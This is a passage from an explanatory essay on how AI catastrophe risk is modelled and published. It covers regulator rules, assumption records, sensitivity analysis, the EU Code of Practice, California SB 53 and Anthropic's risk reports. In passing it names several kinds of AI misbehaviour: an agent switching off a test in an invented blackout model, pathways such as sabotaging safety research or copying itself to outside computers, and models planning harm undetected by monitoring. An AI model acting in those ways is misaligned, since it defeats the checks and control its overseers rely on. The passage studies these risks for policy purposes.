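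The economist Li Gan took the second approach. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the regulator looks for a rule that would let it keep both promises at every level of productivity that the evidence doesn't exclude.

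In Gan's main example, safety research must cut the final risk 57-fold, or by almost six halvings. This takes about 17 months with all of a company's computing power if research productivity matches the central estimate. The regulator has at most 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the permitted delay. If productivity could be less than about 57% (17/30) of the central estimate, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept.

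One rule that can work is to put all computing power into safety first, then follow the normal development path while spare computing power still goes to safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's version of this rule meets both promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

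The regulator needs only a lower limit, not a probability for each level of productivity. But the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would reject the example before considering safety research.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know how an AI company learns about its technology's dangers, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. It proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the company can scale up and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. The result has a similar limitation. The proof assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, but the two camps on AI disagree about that probability.

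A full RDM study could vary that probability too, but it would need a model of how companies, governments and AI systems affect one another. The water agency could start from a standard model of rivers, reservoirs and demand, but AI governance has no model as well tested. One small early attempt, the 2026 project *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, simulates the feedback between AI capabilities, public harm and regulation, and lets users set the parameters. Analysts could run a model like this thousands of times to see when a pause fails. They would still have to agree that it includes the right feedback loops, or repeat the exercise with several models.

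## What must be published so that others can check and change the values?

A model's code shows that an input is 0.20, but not where that number came from or who thinks it is wrong. Jackson and colleagues propose tracking every assumption behind a risk model, along with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, so that whoever maintains the model can tell which assumptions a new event has undermined. Carlsmith published no such record when he revised his estimate in 2022.

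The invented blackout model can serve as an example again. An AI agent switches off a test (0.10), a faulty update goes out (0.30) and the night engineer fails to stop it (0.20), which gives a risk of 0.6% a year. Here are two entries from a record for it, one for a parameter and one for a structural assumption:

| | The engineer's 0.20 | "Defences stay constant" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Probability that the engineer fails to stop the fault before it reaches ten substations, if the test was off and a faulty update went out | The company keeps the same checks and staff all year, whatever happens |
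| Value and range | 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.80 | No number; the alternative is a company that reacts |
| Source | Engineers missed the fault in 4 of 20 drills | The modeller's choice, to keep the model simple |
| Who disputes it, and what they would put instead | The control room manager would put 0.80, because the engineers knew about the drills in advance | The insurer would add a second engineer after any near miss, which halves the 0.20 |
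| Result with their version | 2.4% | About 0.45%, if the near miss comes halfway through the year |
| What would change it | Five or more misses in ten unannounced night drills | Records of what the company did after its last five near misses |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

The definition includes the condition because a reader who overlooks it will estimate a different quantity. "My own guess" is an acceptable source if it is recorded as such. The structural entry is easier to forget. It has no range, so varying the inputs will not reveal it, and testing it requires building the insurer's version and running both.

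### Finding the inputs that matter

A record for a large model could have hundreds of entries, and most disputes over them won't matter much. The simplest way to find the ones that do is to vary one input at a time across its range while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Yearly risk at each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent switches the test off | 0.02, 0.30 | 0.12%, 1.8% | 1.68 points |
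| A faulty update goes out | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.3%, 0.9% | 0.6 points |
| The engineer fails to stop it | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.3%, 2.4% | 2.1 points |

Raising one input at a time adds 1.8 percentage points to the risk for the engineer, 1.2 for the agent and 0.3 for the update, or 3.3 in total. If all three inputs are high, the risk is 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 10.8%, which is 10.2 points above the original 0.6%. The combined increase is larger because the inputs are multiplied together.

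The ranking also depends on the starting point. A pessimist who starts at 10.8% can reduce the risk to 1.35% by lowering the engineer's value, or to 0.72% by lowering the agent's, so the agent's value matters most for her. If the model had a fourth step, an automatic cut-off that the analyst assumed would never fail, the risk would be zero whatever the other three values were, and those values would seem to have no effect.

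Varying all the inputs together avoids this. Only two of the eight combinations of low and high values give a risk above 1.5%, and in both the agent's value and the engineer's value are high. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same with thousands of draws, and the analyst can check which inputs were high in the worst runs. The answer depends on how the inputs are linked. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat all inputs as independent. A record should at least list the pairs that somebody believes are linked. Here, a tight deadline might make both the agent and the engineer skip checks.

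*Shapley attribution* divides the whole difference between two results among the inputs. To explain the 10.2 points, the analyst switches the inputs one at a time from their original values to the high ones, in every possible order, and averages how much each input's switch raises the risk. Switching the engineer's value first adds 1.8 points, and switching it last adds 8.1. Over all six orders, the engineer accounts for 4.65 points on average, the agent for 3.9 and the update for 1.65, which add up to 10.2. The logarithms in the cyberattack example would give similar shares here, but they work only if the model is a pure product, while Shapley attribution works for any model. However, it takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ combinations of values, over a million, so analysts usually try a random sample of the orders.

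Jackson and colleagues suggest repeating the attribution with different experts' numbers. If the inputs keep the same order of importance, the model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong about the world.

None of these methods accounts for what the company could do about the risk. *Value of information* measures how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker first learned the true value of an input. Suppose a blackout costs $500 million, so the expected loss is $3 million a year, and a tamper-proof test that would prevent it costs $5 million a year. On present estimates, the company shouldn't buy the test. Suppose also that the true value of each input is either its low or its high value, with probabilities that make the average equal the original estimate.

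| Input | Chance that it is high | Expected loss if it is high | Gain from then buying the test | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2/7 | $9 million | $4 million | $1.14 million |
| Update | 1/2 | $4.5 million | None | $0 |
| Engineer | 1/7 | $12 million | $7 million | $1 million |

The agent now ranks above the engineer because its high value is twice as likely. Research on the updates is worth nothing, since neither answer would change the decision. But if the company had learned that the agent's value was high and was about to buy the test, the updates would be worth checking, because a low value for them would bring the expected loss back down to $4.5 million.

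### Letting readers change the model

An interactive model, such as the Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument, lets readers enter their own numbers without relying on the modeller's list of disputes. They may then find faults that the modeller missed, as one Reddit user did with the *AI 2027* timelines model.

The tool should let readers change the disputed structural assumptions as well as the numbers. It should also ask readers for their overall estimate before showing them the product of their answers, so that they notice any large gap between the two. The most useful tools would also let readers publish their values with reasons, which would fill in the "who disputes it" row.

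Models also go out of date. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update one, but they generally thought that events should trigger updates, not just a fixed schedule. These events could include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or evidence that a core assumption is false. An assumption can fail without anyone noticing at first. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

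Updates are much easier to follow with a list of changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April and has a changelog for 10 April. One of the changes clarifies that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system, which matters to anyone who relied on the first version.

### What to keep back

Publishing everything could help attackers. For example, a cyberattack model that gives the success rate of each step also shows criminals where they most need help. Workshop participants favoured *tiered disclosure*, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and parameters. Some thought that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its raw values, which can be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. Another electricity company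 could learn a lot from the three steps of the blackout model, but the value of 0.20 is specific to one control room.

But the restricted values may be the ones in dispute, and the public then has to rely on whoever can see them. Jackson and colleagues say that an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't also audit it. They mention NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents, which exists because airlines hesitated to share data with their regulator. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before fixing it.

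A model's structure can also be sensitive if it includes an unknown route to a biological weapon. But the case for secrecy hardly applies to models like Carlsmith's. His 40% for the difficulty of building safe AI is no use to an attacker, so there is little excuse for not publishing every number in such models.

### Do published numbers create false confidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these probabilities mislead governments even when forecasters collect them carefully, because people assume that a probability comes from a sound method. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases like human extinction from AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but AI has no comparable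 theory. Experts therefore rely on personal judgement to put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers are left with only a vague fear when they interpret those numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't help much either. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

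Those figures are so large partly because their example mixes rare events with common ones. If someone checked 2,000 events, all of which the cautious forecaster had given a 1% chance, about 10 would happen instead of the expected 20. If the 1% forecasts were right, there would be roughly a 1% chance of a result that low. But nobody has 2,000 resolved forecasts of rare events that resemble an AI takeover.

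Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is harder to answer. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and "the experts' median was 3%" is not an explanation. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, which is close to asking for an assumption record. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, sees them as an addition to scenario planning and a way to hold people accountable by tracking who predicts AI progress well. Accountability is a good reason to publish short-term forecasts but a weaker reason to publish estimates of extinction risk, since the 2022 tournament found no significant link between accuracy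 on short-term questions and views on long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay suggested that if nobody can estimate the risk, the policies should also help if it is high. This seems right. A decision made without a published number still depends on a judgement about the risk, and that judgement is harder to challenge.

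Another reader pointed out that if people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid is about zero, but it doesn't follow that they can stop deflecting asteroids. A probability of AI catastrophe likewise means little unless the record lists the assumptions about what developers and governments will do in the meantime.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. For each serious risk, a company that signs the Code commits to:

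- write scenarios, with an appropriate number and level of detail
- model the risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", building on those scenarios
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- report the results to the EU's AI Office, with its assumptions about how people will use the model
- justify why the risk is acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

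The last commitment is similar to the "what would change it" row of an assumption record. Companies must also update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and normally every six months for their most capable models. Each update must include a changelog.

The Code does not specify which modelling methods count as "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. Naming such a method would be hard, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus. Companies can give their estimate as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such as "moderate". Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Companies publish a summary if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive information.

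*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires less modelling and more publication. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing such risks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of the assessments and their results. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require scenarios, a risk model or a probability, and doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material".

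A company's own definition can also differ from these two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover both sets of rules, notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers who compare two of OpenAI's assessments have to check which definition applies to each.

### What Anthropic's risk report contains

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes scenarios and a formula, but it rates the risks in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through the part of the report on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The report describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research or an AI that copies itself to outside computers. The formula adds up the expected harm from several kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies terms that cover roughly how likely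 the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely that harm is to get past the company's safeguards.

Most of the terms have ratings between "high" and "very low". For misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the ratings are "high", "low" and "low". If "high" means 0.9 and "low" means 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product is about 0.002. If "low" means 0.2 instead, the product is 0.036, 16 times larger. A reader can see how the argument fits together but can't calculate a result or tell whether they disagree with it.

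The same problem affects comparisons over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. The August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which could mean a risk twice as high or twenty times as high. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a probability range for each term. Touzet and colleagues describe how the UK's National Risk Register places very different threats on one chart, using standard categories of likelihood and impact.

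The walk-through is more useful for finding an assumption that much of the argument depends on. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be able to plan harmful actions without its monitoring detecting it. Several of the low ratings are based on taking the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it, so they would all rise if the assumption were wrong. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one of its models had caused an incident. Reviewing them would be an obvious trigger for updating an assumption record.

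Readers can't correct a rating for a scenario that the report omits. The August report has no chapter on cyberattacks, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls them the biggest driver of change in the document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but he thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

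Outsiders also had a smaller role in the newer report. Anthropic published the 2025 pilot together with an independent review by METR. In August 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an external review but, as Mowshowitz notes, did not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits the risk reports with improving transparency, but finds that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.
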